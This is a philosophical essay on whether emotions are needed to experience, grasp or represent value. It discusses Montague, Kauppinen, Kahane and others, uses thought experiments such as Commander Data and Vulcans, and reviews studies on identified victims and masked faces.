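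We can imagine a woman, Cleo, who has always felt at puns what Ben feels at funerals, and vice versa. She is otherwise like him, so she laughs at puns and cries at funerals. When she hears Ben's pun, her experience presents it as meriting the feeling that Ben has at funerals. Is she wrong about the pun?

If nothing about the two feelings makes one of them more suitable for puns, something else would have to determine which feeling a pun merits, as etiquette determines where the forks go. Funniness would then depend on a standard that the feeling gives no clue about. Ben would be aware that the pun met this standard but have no idea what the standard was, which isn't much like being struck by how funny something is.

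Montague would more naturally say that Cleo is impossible. She thinks evaluative phenomenology is essentially representational, so what Ben feels at funerals is by its nature a way of experiencing loss, and nobody could have that feeling towards a pun without experiencing the pun as a loss. This answer is attractive, but it means we identify grief partly as the feeling that presents things as losses, rather than by its feel alone. If we then explain a loss as what merits grief, our account is circular again.

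A defender might look for a feature of the feeling that makes it suit some objects better than others but that we can describe without naming the value. Mitchell's favour and disfavour are the best candidates. If Ben's feeling at funerals is a way of being against something, it can be right or wrong in a way that a tickle can't, and we can say so without mentioning loss. This would be some reason to think Cleo is wrong about the pun, provided there is nothing in the pun to be against.

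However, favour and disfavour are too general, as shame and regret showed. A sunset and a pun may both merit favour, but only the pun is funny. To distinguish the two cases, we would have to describe the kind of favour involved in amusement, perhaps by mentioning its playfulness or the urge to laugh. Mitchell's irreducible attitudes don't consist of such things. Kriegel could appeal to these features, but if amusement includes the judgement that the pun is funny, we still need the concept of funniness to describe it.

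Goodness itself is even harder to explain in this way. If a good thing is one that merits favour, we need to say what makes an attitude a kind of favour. As Howard reports, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen put this challenge to fitting-attitude theorists in general. Respecting and protecting something are ways of being for it, while pondering it is not, and it is difficult to say why without mentioning goodness. They suggest that the positive attitudes might share some motivational element. Mitchell would have trouble using this suggestion because he denies that favour is a desire, though he could perhaps appeal to a weaker pull towards the object.

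Montague can avoid the circularity by declining to explain funniness or goodness through feelings. The constitution claim doesn't include the first premise of the derivation, so she can say that amusement makes the pun appear funny and leave it to others to explain what makes it funny. She would then have to accept without further explanation, as with Vanello's objection to resemblance, that this feeling presents funniness and not some other property.

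## Whether a being without affect could know what goodness is

If things appear good or bad to people through their feelings, someone who felt nothing might never find out what goodness is. The best-known argument of this kind is about colour. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who grows up in a black-and-white room and learns every physical fact about human colour vision from black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she apparently learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical, since Mary already knew all the physical ones.

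A similar argument about value doesn't need that conclusion. Consider someone who has never had any affect, a term that covers emotions, moods, pleasure and pain. The argument would go like this:

1. This person could know everything about value that one can learn without feeling, such as which things are bad, what makes them bad, and how people respond to them.
2. If the person then had an emotion for the first time, they would learn something new.
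3. Part of what they learned would be about value, and not only about emotions.
4. So someone without affect can't know everything about value.

Few people would deny the second premise. The third is much more controversial, and Mary's case doesn't settle it. If Mary learns a fact, it is a fact about seeing red, which leaves open whether she learns anything about the colour itself. If red is just a way of reflecting light, she knew what it was before she left the room. The conclusion is also fairly modest, since someone can know what a thing is without knowing everything about it.

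### Two verdicts on Commander Data

In a post on The Brains Blog, Montague discusses Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek* who has no emotions. She claims that Data may be able to say that a death is sad, but can't experience its sadness, and so can't experience value in the way that emotions make possible. She also makes what she calls a stronger claim, that he doesn't really know what value and disvalue are. These claims would apply equally to a person born without emotions.

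The weaker claim follows almost directly from what Montague means by experiencing value. Even Deonna and Teroni could accept it, since they agree that danger appears to people through a feeling. The stronger claim needs an argument, and Montague offers only her comparison with a blind person's knowledge of red in the post.

Data is less like the blind person than he seems. The blind person has to ask someone what colour the tomato is, because he can't work it out by thinking. But if Data hears that a woman died a week before her first grandchild was born, he can work out for himself that this is sad and explain why. Montague could reply that a blind person with a light meter could also identify red things without help. That is true, but the blind person couldn't learn from the meter why anyone would care about red, whereas Data can say what the grandmother and the child have lost.

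We also can't easily tell how far to trust our intuitions about Data. Simon Frith, the reader who raised the case of the friend's enemy, doubts that people can be aware of a sad event without feeling anything about it. If he is right, none of us has ever been in Data's position, so we may underestimate or overestimate what Data could understand.

### Feeling pain for the first time

The argument is stronger when it concerns pain. Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who felt pain for the first time would gain new normative knowledge. According to Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Kahane thinks this person would learn why pain is bad and why we should not inflict it on others. Kahane uses the argument against internalism about practical reason, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on their own motivations.

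Mørch describes a version of Mary who was born unable to feel bodily pain but knows all the physiology of pain. She finds a cure, takes it, and then badly burns her hand. Very plausibly, she learns something about the badness of pain. Lee, in *Metaethical Experientialism*, likewise argues that anyone who knows what extreme pain feels like is in a position to know that it is bad. Lee recommends that doubters press a hand against a hot skillet for several seconds and then reconsider.

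But Mary learns that an experience is bad, and Lee limits the thesis to the value of experiences. Lee accepts that we may not be able to learn, for example, what is morally obligatory from knowing how things feel. Lee has good reason for this limit. Something can look red to a person when nothing red is there, but, as Lee points out, nobody can be in pain without something bad happening, because the pain itself is bad. Anna's grief is like seeing red, since it would have hurt just as much if the caller had confused her friend with someone else and her friend were alive. So she may learn from the hurt that grieving is bad, but she can't learn in the same way that the death is bad.

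Mary might still use what she learned about badness from burning her hand to judge that other things, such as a death, are bad. This would be awkward for Montague, because a being with pains but no emotions could then know what disvalue is. Montague could reply that Mary would know only what it is for something to be bad, not what it is for something to be sad or offensive.

Mørch's own claim is that the way pain feels explains why people avoid it. Mary learned from her physiology books that people try to avoid pain, and once she has burned her hand, she also understands why. She has no further question about why something that feels like this would make people avoid it. Mørch also imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't even know that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a nail, she can predict at once that anyone who has this feeling will try to avoid it unless they have some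 reason not to. She doesn't need to observe several cases first, as she would with a law of physics.

An affectless being could predict people's behaviour perfectly and still miss something important about them. Data, the android in Star Trek, may know that bereaved people often can't bring themselves to throw away an old coat. Someone who has grieved also understands why, but that isn't knowledge of whether they are right to keep it, and it may be an insight into grief and not into death.

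In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq revives Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance to explain what Mary gains when she sees red. Such knowledge is direct awareness of a thing, as distinct from knowing truths about it or knowing how to do something. On this view, a sensation of pain can itself be evidence for the belief that pain is bad.

Atiq extends the idea to other people's suffering. He argues that anyone acquainted with what another person's suffering is like would be motivated to relieve it, so a person who doesn't care about it is ignorant of something. Nobody can be directly acquainted with someone else's pain, but the distress we feel when we empathise comes close. This is an attractive explanation of what a callous person is missing, but it applies only where somebody suffers. A painless death can still be sad, and Nadia can be indignant about Owen's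 remark even if the trainee never hears of it.

### Grasping value through what emotions tell us to do

A theory about the value of remarks and deaths has to explain how feelings help people understand things other than feelings. Kauppinen (2024) offers such a theory in *How Emotions Grasp Value*. He distinguishes three things that Mary might grasp: a property (what it is for something to be red), a fact (that this tomato is red) and an explanation (why tomatoes are red). Grasping a fact differs from knowing it. Mary can know from her reading that there is a red tomato in the kitchen, but she doesn't fully grasp this until she has seen something red.

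Kauppinen borrows another example from David Bourget. You may know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth. You then learn that this is roughly the difference between a basketball and a small apple seed, and picture the two side by side. You already knew the fact, but Bourget would say you grasp it only now.

According to Kauppinen, a person has a phenomenal grasp of a property only if the felt character of their experience shows what it is to have that property. He also assumes that if people can grasp a property this way, nobody fully grasps it without doing so. To apply this to value, he needs an account of what emotional experience is like.

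Kauppinen finds a model in the Stoics. Epictetus wrote that even a sage will turn pale at a sudden crash, but will then refuse to accept that there is anything to fear. Kauppinen takes this first impression to be something like an instruction. In fear, the instruction is to get away to protect yourself. In guilt, it is to make amends to repair a relationship, and in grief, it is to dwell on what you have lost to keep it at the centre of your life. If you go along with the feeling, you become motivated to act. But you can have the feeling without the motivation, as when you read about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti and feel angry, but know that nothing can be done about it now.

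This leaves out part of what emotions are like, because someone who is angry feels an urge to hit back and also feels that the other person deserves it. Kauppinen therefore adds a second instruction, which is to treat certain features of the emotion's object as a reason to respond, strong enough to act on unless there are weighty considerations against it. He calls the combined view dual directivism. An emotion is fitting if those features really give you such a reason. Fear of an overfriendly poodle isn't fitting, because nothing about the poodle gives you a strong reason to run away.

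The argument that grasping value requires feeling then goes roughly as follows:

1. Values are positive or negative, and by their nature they call for responses. If something is disgusting, for example, there is a reason to avoid contact with it.
2. An experience can show what it is for something to have a value only if the experience is itself positive or negative and tells the person how to respond.
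3. Only emotions and similar feelings, such as felt attraction and aversion, are like this.
4. So nobody can have a phenomenal grasp of value without feeling.

Kauppinen reaches this conclusion while denying that emotion is a kind of perception. He once defended a view close to perceptualism, but he now accepts the objections from reasons and from transparency. So the claim that affectless people miss something about value doesn't depend on perceptualism. It doesn't depend on the constitution claim either, because Kauppinen leaves open whether an emotion's feel explains its content or the reverse.

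Kauppinen's main example comes from *Les Misérables*. Jean Valjean, who has spent years at hard labour after an unjust conviction, steals silver from a bishop who has treated him kindly. When he is caught, the bishop tells the police that the silver was a gift, and Jean goes free. Soon afterwards he steals an orphan boy's only coin, knowing that this is wrong but not caring. Later he lies awake all night weeping with guilt and shame. Hugo writes that the wrongness of what he did appeared to him "with a clearness which he had never hitherto witnessed". Kauppinen adds that if Jean had tried just as hard to find the boy, but felt no more than he would when doing his taxes, he would not have fully grasped what he had done.

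The example shows convincingly that people can know they did wrong without fully appreciating it. It is weaker evidence about Data, because Jean was capable of guilt all along and had presumably felt it before. At first he lacks a full grasp of one fact about himself, whereas Montague's stronger verdict is about what value is. As with Anna, new thoughts may explain the change, since Jean spends the night comparing what he did to the boy with what the bishop did for him.

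Kauppinen replies that no neutral thought could make value manifest, because values are too different from other properties. This reply relies on his second premise, which is open to doubt. An experience doesn't generally have to resemble what it represents, since nobody's experience of a square is square. People can also understand an instruction without feeling any pull to follow it, as when a visitor reads a sign telling staff to wash their hands. Kauppinen himself suggests that calling something dangerous is essentially saying that there is reason to escape from it. Data can understand that there is reason to escape from a gorilla, so it is not clear what he fails to understand about danger.

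Kauppinen can say that understanding an instruction is not the same as having an experience that instructs you. That is correct, but it makes the claim about phenomenal grasp nearly true by definition. The argument then depends mostly on the assumption that a full grasp has to be phenomenal. That assumption is natural for redness but less so for shapes. Kauppinen thinks we grasp squares better than thousand-sided figures because we can't tell a thousand-sided figure from similar shapes by looking. Yet a geometer who can prove everything provable about thousand-sided figures doesn't seem to be in any doubt about what they are.

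### One child or eight

Kauppinen also argues that people have trouble grasping value exactly where they have trouble feeling the right emotions. For example, few people feel a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one, and people struggle to grasp how much worse a thousand deaths are. He cites an experiment by Kogut and Ritov in which people gave more to save one child than to save eight.

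Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, gave questionnaires to 153 students at the Hebrew University who had just earned 20 shekels in an unrelated study. Each student read about either one sick child or a group of eight, whose lives depended on a drug that would cost 1.5 million shekels in total. Some of the questionnaires also gave the children's names and ages and showed a picture. The students could then put real money in an envelope. The average donations, in shekels, were:

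| | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| With names, ages and picture | 10.71 | 5.03 |
| Without them | 6.59 | 8.17 |

Students who could see who the victims were gave about twice as much for one child as for eight. Without this information, the difference was not statistically significant. In a later experiment about funding places for gifted children from poor families, students also rated their sympathy on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged 5.60 for one named child and 4.32 for a named group. But sympathy was not always weaker for groups. When the children had no names or pictures, ratings averaged 5.52 for the group and 4.55 for the single child.

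The result may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a similar experiment from a companion paper, Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect*, with 1,835 Americans recruited online. They found no sign that people would give more to one identified child than to eight, or feel more distress or sympathy. The donations were hypothetical and capped at five dollars, and many people offered the maximum, which could have hidden some differences in giving. But the cap didn't apply to the ratings of distress and sympathy.

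Kauppinen's argument requires only that people feel about the same for one child as for eight, not that they feel more for the one. The replication supports this weaker claim. It is less clear whether this limits what people understand. Kogut and Ritov also gave some students a choice between helping one named child and helping a group of seven others. These students gave an average of 5.29 shekels to the group and 2.29 to the single child. When they could compare the two, they apparently had no difficulty seeing which loss would be worse. Kauppinen can say that they knew this without fully grasping it, but the experiment measured donations and feelings, not how well the students grasped the difference.

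A simpler explanation of why feeling and understanding fail together is that people find it hard to picture large numbers of anything. Bourget's basketball and apple seed help people picture the size of the Sun, and their difficulty with that has nothing to do with emotion. If people can't picture a million deaths, they will neither feel the right amount about them nor have a vivid idea of how bad they are, and the failure of feeling need not explain the failure of understanding.

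Kauppinen's other example is psychopathy. If psychopaths can't feel guilt, his account implies that they can know they have wronged someone but can't fully understand what wrongness is, and he predicts that they will have trouble with unfamiliar moral situations. Such trouble would be better evidence than the example of large numbers, but only if it came from the missing guilt and not from, say, impulsiveness or a lack of interest in the question.

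### What the affectless person would be missing

Philosophers who reject Jackson's conclusion describe what Mary gains in other ways, and each description suggests an account of what Data lacks. David Lewis thought that she gains only abilities, such as being able to imagine and recognise the experience of seeing red. Data might likewise lack only the ability to imagine grief and to notice at a glance that something is sad.

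Mørch thinks that this can't fully explain the case of pain, since it is unclear what ability Maya would gain in coming to understand why people avoid pain. But she considers Kahane's argument more vulnerable. Perhaps someone who has just felt pain for the first time has become able to condemn it in a new way, rather than discovered the fact that it is bad. Some opponents will also deny that there are facts about value to discover. Kahane answers that the badness of pain forces itself on us just as its feel does, and through that feel. This is a good answer about pain, but not about deaths or remarks, since the sadness of the friend's death doesn't force itself on Boris, who is delighted.

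Perhaps Data instead lacks a second way of thinking about a fact he already knows. John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper who was making a mess, then realising that the torn bag was in his own cart. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could have known all along that John Perry was making a mess. Thinking "I am making a mess" added nothing to the facts about the supermarket, but it made him stop and rearrange the bag. Similarly, Jean knew he had wronged the boy, and afterwards he thought of the same wrong in a way he couldn't ignore.

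This reply is compatible with part of Montague's view. In everyday English, saying that someone doesn't know what red is may just mean that they have never seen it. In that sense Data doesn't know what value is. But he would only be missing a way of thinking about value, and would not have failed to discover anything about value itself.

A more hostile critic will reject the argument's third premise and say that when Data first feels grief, he learns only about grief. This objection is weak for pain, where the bad thing is the feeling itself, but serious for grief. Montague can answer that grief presents the death as sad, so a person who learns what grief is like also learns how the sadness of a death appears. Whether this tells them what that sadness is depends on what kind of property it is. If a death is sad independently of anyone's response, Data could know everything about its sadness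 and lack only one way of being aware of it.

The stronger verdict is easier to defend on a fitting-attitude account. If a sad death is one that merits grief, someone who doesn't know what grief is like has an incomplete idea of what the death merits. They may still know what sadness is, just as a vet can know exactly what it is for a plant to be poisonous to cats without knowing how a poisoned cat feels. But the vet only has to know what the plant causes. To know that a death merits grief, Data has to see why grief in particular would be the right response, and it is much less clear that he could do this from a description.

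General principles create a different problem. Alison Hills objects to perceptual accounts of moral understanding because people don't seem able to see principles, character traits or social systems. Kauppinen considers whether this objection also applies to his view. People can have feelings about a social system, but it is hard to say what emotion would correspond to the principle that there is a strong reason to keep promises. He replies that people grasp such principles through individual cases, which is why papers in ethics contain so many examples. People generalise from how they feel about the cases, and he is willing to say that anyone who can't do this has no phenomenal grasp of the principle.

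That seems right about the way many people learn principles, but it doesn't show that they can't fully grasp one without feeling. Kauppinen states his assumption about full grasp in two ways that aren't equivalent. In one version, a full grasp must be phenomenal when a phenomenal grasp is possible, which allows for a full grasp of principles that nobody can feel. In the other, people can fully grasp only what they can grasp phenomenally, so nobody could fully grasp those principles. The second version is very hard to believe. The students who gave more to seven children than to one may well have understood the principle that more deaths are worse, whatever they felt.

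### Vulcans

Data is not an ideal test case, because Montague's example leaves open whether he is conscious. She denies that a non-conscious machine has any thoughts, so if Data were not conscious, he wouldn't know what value is, or even what a teacup is. His lack of emotions would not be the reason. To find out what emotions contribute, we need a being who is conscious but has no affect.

Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* discusses beings that David Chalmers calls Vulcans, which are conscious but never feel happiness, suffering, pleasure or pain. They may still want to advance science, help others or raise a family, and Chalmers says they value these goals although they feel nothing when they achieve them. He introduced Vulcans to ask whether it would be wrong to kill one, and thinks it would be monstrous. David DeGrazia imagines angels who are similar to Vulcans and thinks they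 would have nothing at stake. He wonders whether we should even say that they have values.

Suppose a Vulcan doctor, Varis, has a dying patient who wants to see his daughter. Varis judges that it would be bad if he died without seeing her, and drives across the city to fetch her. Varis can explain why it would be bad, and she would have stayed at the hospital if he had asked for his daughter to be kept away. Montague can allow that Varis's conscious judgement represents value, and deny only that she experiences value. It is harder to accept that Varis doesn't really know what badness is, when she understands so well what would be bad for this man and acts to prevent it.

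Varis would certainly miss something about his pain. She could see that it stops him from talking to his daughter, but if Kahane is right, she wouldn't know what makes it bad in itself. A doctor who had once had a broken leg would know this better.

Kauppinen would say that Varis has an incomplete grasp of the other values too. She treats her patient's wish as a strong reason to fetch the daughter, which is part of what an emotion would have led her to do, but she does so without feeling anything. Even though she has never felt pleasure or pain, she might still experience something as good if Kriegel is right that wanting and deciding present their objects as good and have a feel distinct from both.

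Kauppinen could answer that a felt pull towards fetching the daughter is a felt attraction, which he counts as affect, so Varis wouldn't be a true Vulcan. Shepherd notes that Vulcans are impossible on some theories of how motivation relates to consciousness. Human thinking is full of slight positive and negative feelings, such as curiosity and a sense of effort. But Shepherd doubts that every possible mind must be like this, since we can make sense of unconscious desires and preferences.

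If Varis can want things without feeling any pull, the stronger verdict implies that she devotes her life to doing good without knowing what goodness is. People can pursue something without knowing what it is, as they did when they drank water for thousands of years before anyone knew what water was. But they lacked a theory of water, while Varis could have the best theory of goodness there is.

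## Whether a state without consciousness can be about value in its own right

Varis, the doctor who feels nothing about her patients, still makes conscious judgements about what would be good or bad for them. A further question is whether a state that isn't conscious at all could be about value. Suppose Petra's sister cancels a visit for the third time. Petra replies that it doesn't matter, and she means it. That evening she bangs the kitchen drawers and answers every message except her sister's. The next morning she realises she was angry. If she felt no anger at the time, some state of hers still seems to have represented the cancellation as a slight.

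The exclusivity claim implies that an unfelt state can't be about a slight. The constitution claim leaves this open, because it concerns only emotions that people feel. To infer the exclusivity claim from the constitution claim, a philosopher needs a theory of what makes any state about anything.

### A thermometer, a note and a thought

A thermometer in a pharmacy fridge has a red band above eight degrees. One morning the needle is in the band. The pharmacist, Ines, thinks the vaccines have spoiled and writes "These vaccines are spoiled" on a note for her colleague. The band, the note and the thought all seem to be about something bad.

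The red band on the fridge thermometer marks temperatures that are bad for vaccines only because somebody painted it there for that purpose. On a yoghurt maker, the same band could mark the right temperature. The needle is a better candidate for being about something without our help, since it moves with the temperature whether or not anyone looks. But it also moves with the expansion of the metal inside it and with how long someone has left the door open. If Ines warms the thermometer in her hand, the needle correctly shows how warm the metal is. It is wrong only about the fridge, which it is about because people use it to measure the temperature there.

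The meaning of Ines's note depends on people in a similar way. The marks "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German, and the ink alone doesn't determine which meaning they have.

Ines's thought seems to be about the vaccines without anyone having to interpret it. If it did need an interpreter, the interpreter's thought would also need content, and so would need an interpreter too. So it seems that some states must have original content, which they have in their own right. The note has derived content, which it has only through its relation to other states with content. Derived content is still content, and Ines's colleague can learn from the note that the vaccines have spoiled.

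### The phenomenal intentionality theory

According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, original content comes from consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the May 2026 revision of its entry, distinguishes three versions:

- Weak: some states are about things in virtue of how they feel.
- Moderate: any other states that are about things get their content at least partly from felt states.
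- Strong: no other states are about anything.

The entry treats the moderate version as the theory proper and counts Montague among the philosophers who hold that version or a similar one. The constitution claim implies only the weak version.

Several of the main arguments also support only the weak version. Terence Horgan and John Tienson point out that when you see a red pen on a table, the red appears to belong to the pen, and the pen appears to be at a certain distance from you. This is part of what the experience is like. They argue that two creatures whose experiences felt exactly the same throughout their lives would therefore share many perceptual beliefs and, through them, many other beliefs. Even if they are right, other states could have content that has nothing to do with feeling.

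Charles Siewert argues that felt states are accurate or inaccurate without anyone having to interpret them. If it looks to you as if something X-shaped is in front of you, the experience is accurate if there is and inaccurate otherwise. Brie Gertler replies that the content may determine the feel, rather than the reverse. The constitution claim faces the same difficulty.

The argument from determinacy, if it works, supports the moderate version. Defenders of the theory argue that a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth still couldn't tell whether you were thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, because wherever there is one there is the other. Yet you are definitely thinking about rabbits. They conclude that consciousness determines which you are thinking about, since the two thoughts feel different. One could argue in the same way that no physical fact about Petra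 determines whether her state is about a slight or just a third cancellation.

This argument requires abstract thoughts to have a rich felt character, which many philosophers deny. Also, if the physical facts leave content open while consciousness settles it, then consciousness must be something over and above the physical facts. Anyone with good reasons to think the mind is physical will therefore doubt that the physical facts leave content open.

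John Searle starts instead from the fact that we always think of things in one way rather than another. Lois Lane can think about Superman without thinking about Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Searle argues that nothing unconscious could account for this difference, so unconscious states have content only as dispositions to have conscious states. But unconscious states seem to differ in this way too. The cancelled visit is also a quiet weekend at home, and Petra bangs the drawers because of the cancellation, not because of the quiet weekend. Searle would have to explain this by what she is disposed to think consciously, but that evening she was disposed to think that the cancellation didn't matter.

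### What the step to exclusivity needs

The argument from the constitution claim to the exclusivity claim would go like this:

1. In emotion, value appears to people through the emotion's felt character.
2. A state without consciousness has no felt character.
3. So value can't appear to people through such a state in the way it appears in emotion.
4. So such a state can't be about value.

The first three steps are fine if the constitution claim is true, but the last doesn't follow. A swimmer feels how cold the sea is, while a friend on the beach believes it is cold only from reading the temperature on the lifeguard's board. The friend's belief is still about the cold. Similarly, people may experience value through feeling and also represent it in other ways.

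The premise that all original content is phenomenal could fill the gap. Petra's unfelt anger then couldn't be about a slight in its own right, but it could still have derived content. The exclusivity claim therefore requires the strong version of the theory, on which unfelt states have no content at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relatively few philosophers hold that version, and all three versions concern only states that actually exist. The claim that no unfelt state could possibly be about value, whether in an animal, a Martian or a machine, is stronger.

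This premise also requires consciousness but not affect. Varis's judgement that it would be bad for her patient to die without seeing his daughter is conscious. If conscious judgements have a felt character of their own, as Montague believes, Varis's judgement can have original content about badness even though she has no emotions. So Montague's denial that a non-conscious machine could think about value does not depend on her account of emotion.

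The other possible premise is that only affect can represent value. This would exclude Varis, but also Anna's judgement in the hour before she grieved, and Montague allows that such a judgement represents value. A defender could say that Anna's judgement gets its content from grief she has felt on other occasions, much as someone who has gone blind can still think about red. But this reply needs an argument that a being without affect couldn't think about value at all, which is even harder to show than that such a being doesn't fully know what value is.

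Consciousness is also absent from the premise that only affect can represent value. If some affect is unfelt, an unfelt state could be about value even if that premise is true. The defender would have to add that all affect is felt, or that affect represents value only when someone feels it.

### What Petra's anger was about

Kauppinen responds to cases like Petra's by suggesting that many so-called unconscious emotions are felt but unattended. Stress can affect how a whole day feels without the person thinking about it, and Petra's anger may have made the evening feel different even though her attention was on the drawers. If so, her anger isn't an example of an unfelt state.

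This probably describes many such evenings correctly. People sometimes notice a fridge's hum only when it stops, though they were presumably hearing it before. The description is less convincing if Petra's husband asked her whether she was angry, and she thought about it carefully and found no anger. David Bourget and David Pitt suggest that people can have conscious states they are unaware of, so even then she might have felt angry. But Montague's description of grief relies on introspection, and the more feelings people can miss, the less they can rely on introspection to learn what an emotion feels like.

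If Petra really felt no anger, a defender of the phenomenal intentionality theory has to say either that her state was about nothing or that it derived its content from conscious states. Galen Strawson takes the first option for beliefs that people hold while thinking about something else. He thinks having such a belief is just being disposed to have certain conscious thoughts. Similarly, Petra may only have been disposed to feel angry, which is another of Kauppinen's suggestions.

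But Petra did more than wait to become angry. She answered every message except her sister's. A natural explanation is that something in her was about her sister. A defender of the first option can reply that it is useful to treat her brain as if it represented the slight, though strictly it doesn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, both sides agree that unconscious states affect behaviour, respond to the environment and have no feel. They disagree only about whether these states really have content, which is a fairly small disagreement for the exclusivity claim to depend on.

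If Petra's anger had derived content, that content might come from a potential for consciousness. On Searle's view, her state was about the slight because it was a disposition to feel consciously angry about it. This fits the next morning well, when she did feel angry. The evening is harder to explain, because she was disposed then to think forgiving thoughts about her sister, and her behaviour showed that she was angry. Christopher Peacocke raises a similar problem with the case of a man who sincerely thinks non-sexist thoughts but behaves in sexist ways. We naturally ascribe sexist beliefs to him because of his behaviour, whatever he is disposed to think.

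Kriegel has also proposed an account that can take behaviour into consideration, on which an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideally rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would ascribe that content to it. The content derives from the interpreter's conscious states, though the interpreter need not exist. An ideal interpreter would surely conclude from the unanswered message, the banging and whatever was happening in Petra's brain that she was angry about a slight. But if these facts are enough to show what her state was about, they may also be enough to make it about that, and the interpreter's consciousness seems to add little.

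In his early paper on emotion, Kriegel asks instead what makes an unfelt state an emotion, a question he needs to answer because he thinks emotions are essentially feelings. He considers requiring every emotion to be at least potentially conscious, but it is unclear what "potentially" means here. The requirement also seems too strict, because some emotional processing in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, could probably never become conscious. He therefore requires only that the state bear some suitable relation to felt emotion, and leaves open what that relation is.

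Kriegel starts by asking what distinguishes mental states from everything else. Being about something doesn't, because road signs are about things too. Having original content doesn't either, since it is hard to see why a state deep in the visual system should have more of it than a sentence. The role a state plays in a mind doesn't distinguish it either, because something in an ecosystem might play a matching role. Kriegel concludes that conscious states are our prototypes of the mental, and that other states count as mental through their relation to them. He thinks it reasonable to presume, though he doesn't claim to prove, that unfelt emotions likewise count as emotions through their relation to felt ones.

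On this account, Petra was angry all evening because her state was suitably related to felt anger. But we can't infer from this what her anger was about, or why it was about that, because a state could count as anger through its relation to feeling and still get its content in some other way.

### Hidden faces and a fruit drink

Some psychologists think they have produced unfelt affect in the laboratory. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, asked 39 students how thirsty they were and then had them classify faces as male or female. Just before each of these faces, the computer showed another face for 16 milliseconds. In one set of eight trials, the hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry. Afterwards, half the students rated their mood and then poured themselves as much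 of a lemon-lime drink as they wanted, while the other half poured the drink first.

The hidden faces made a large difference to thirsty students. The researchers estimated the following values for a student whose thirst was one standard deviation above average:

| Hidden faces | Poured (ml) | Drank (ml) | Mood (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 | 12 | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 | 29 | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 | 46 | 1.70 |

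The differences in mood were not statistically significant, and they went in the wrong direction to explain the drinking. The faces had no significant effect on students who weren't thirsty. In a later test, students picked out the hidden faces 51.6% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

In another experiment, 29 students took a single sip and said how much they would pay for a can. Thirsty students who answered right after seeing the faces offered about 38 cents if the faces were happy and 10 cents if they were angry. A 20-item questionnaire, with items such as "irritable" and "enthusiastic", showed no reliable change in how they felt. Winkielman and Berridge (2004), in *Unconscious emotion*, argue from evidence of this kind that emotion itself can be unconscious.

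The evidence that the students felt nothing is weaker than the evidence that they behaved differently. Students who filled in the mood questionnaire straight after seeing the faces, before tasting the drink, showed no difference in what they would pay. The students who did show a difference filled it in later, and a slight, brief feeling could have passed by then.

In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior* (2018), Winkielman and Gogolushko repeated the drinking task with 50 students. These students also drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, with no significant change in mood. But they drank no more after positive words than after negative ones, and the thirsty students drank less after positive words. Winkielman and Gogolushko call their conclusion about feelings very tentative and allow that a more sensitive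 measure might detect a change. Kauppinen could therefore say that the students had feelings they didn't attend to.

But even if the students felt nothing, it wouldn't follow that they had an unfelt state that was about value. The hidden faces may have led them to represent the drink as good, or may just have made them more ready to pour, as opening a tap further lets out more water without representing the water as good. The ratings in the second experiment fit the latter explanation quite well. After happy faces, thirsty students wanted more of the drink and would pay more for it, but they didn't find it any more delicious.

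It is also unclear what the reaction would have been about. The faces caused it, but it affected what the students did with an unrelated drink. Winkielman and colleagues aimed for a general positive or negative reaction, so their results can't show that anyone unconsciously represented a specific value such as danger or offensiveness. And even if the students represented the drink as good, they were conscious people who had enjoyed many drinks before, so we can't tell from the experiments whether their unfelt reactions had this content in their own right or derived it from earlier feelings.

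### Whether fear could be about danger by tracking it

Tracking theories propose another source of original content. They hold that a state is about something because of its causal, informational or historical relation to that thing, which need not involve consciousness. On the simplest version, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, which makes mistakes hard to explain. If dogs frighten Leila, and so do coats that look like dogs in the dark, her fear would be about dogs or coats, so it would be right even when a coat caused it.

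Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander have defended, avoids this problem by appealing to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Fear presumably helped animals survive by getting them away from things that would have injured them. So fear may have the function of responding to danger, in which case Leila's fear misfires when she runs from a coat.

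On Jesse Prinz's view, as Kauppinen describes it, the bodily changes in an emotion represent the external conditions that they reliably track. Leila's pounding heart would then be about danger, apparently even if she didn't feel it pounding. Kauppinen objects that this content isn't part of what Leila experiences. That is a good objection to using Prinz's view to explain how danger appears to people, but it leaves open whether an unfelt state could be about danger.

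A tracking theorist has to explain why Leila's fear is about danger rather than the natural features that make things dangerous. A dog is dangerous because of its teeth and temper, a cliff because of its height, and a gas leak because the gas is explosive. Fear can respond to all three, and all three are likely to injure someone. People can also learn to fear new things, such as radiation, that look nothing like the old ones. So fear can probably track something more general than teeth or height.

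It is less clear that what such a state singles out is a value. A biologist can say what is likely to injure an animal without saying that injury is bad, and natural selection would have worked the same way even if injury weren't bad. Selection ultimately depends on how many offspring an animal has, but we also can't say that fear is about whatever reduces that number, because contraception reduces it and people who use contraception are not in danger.

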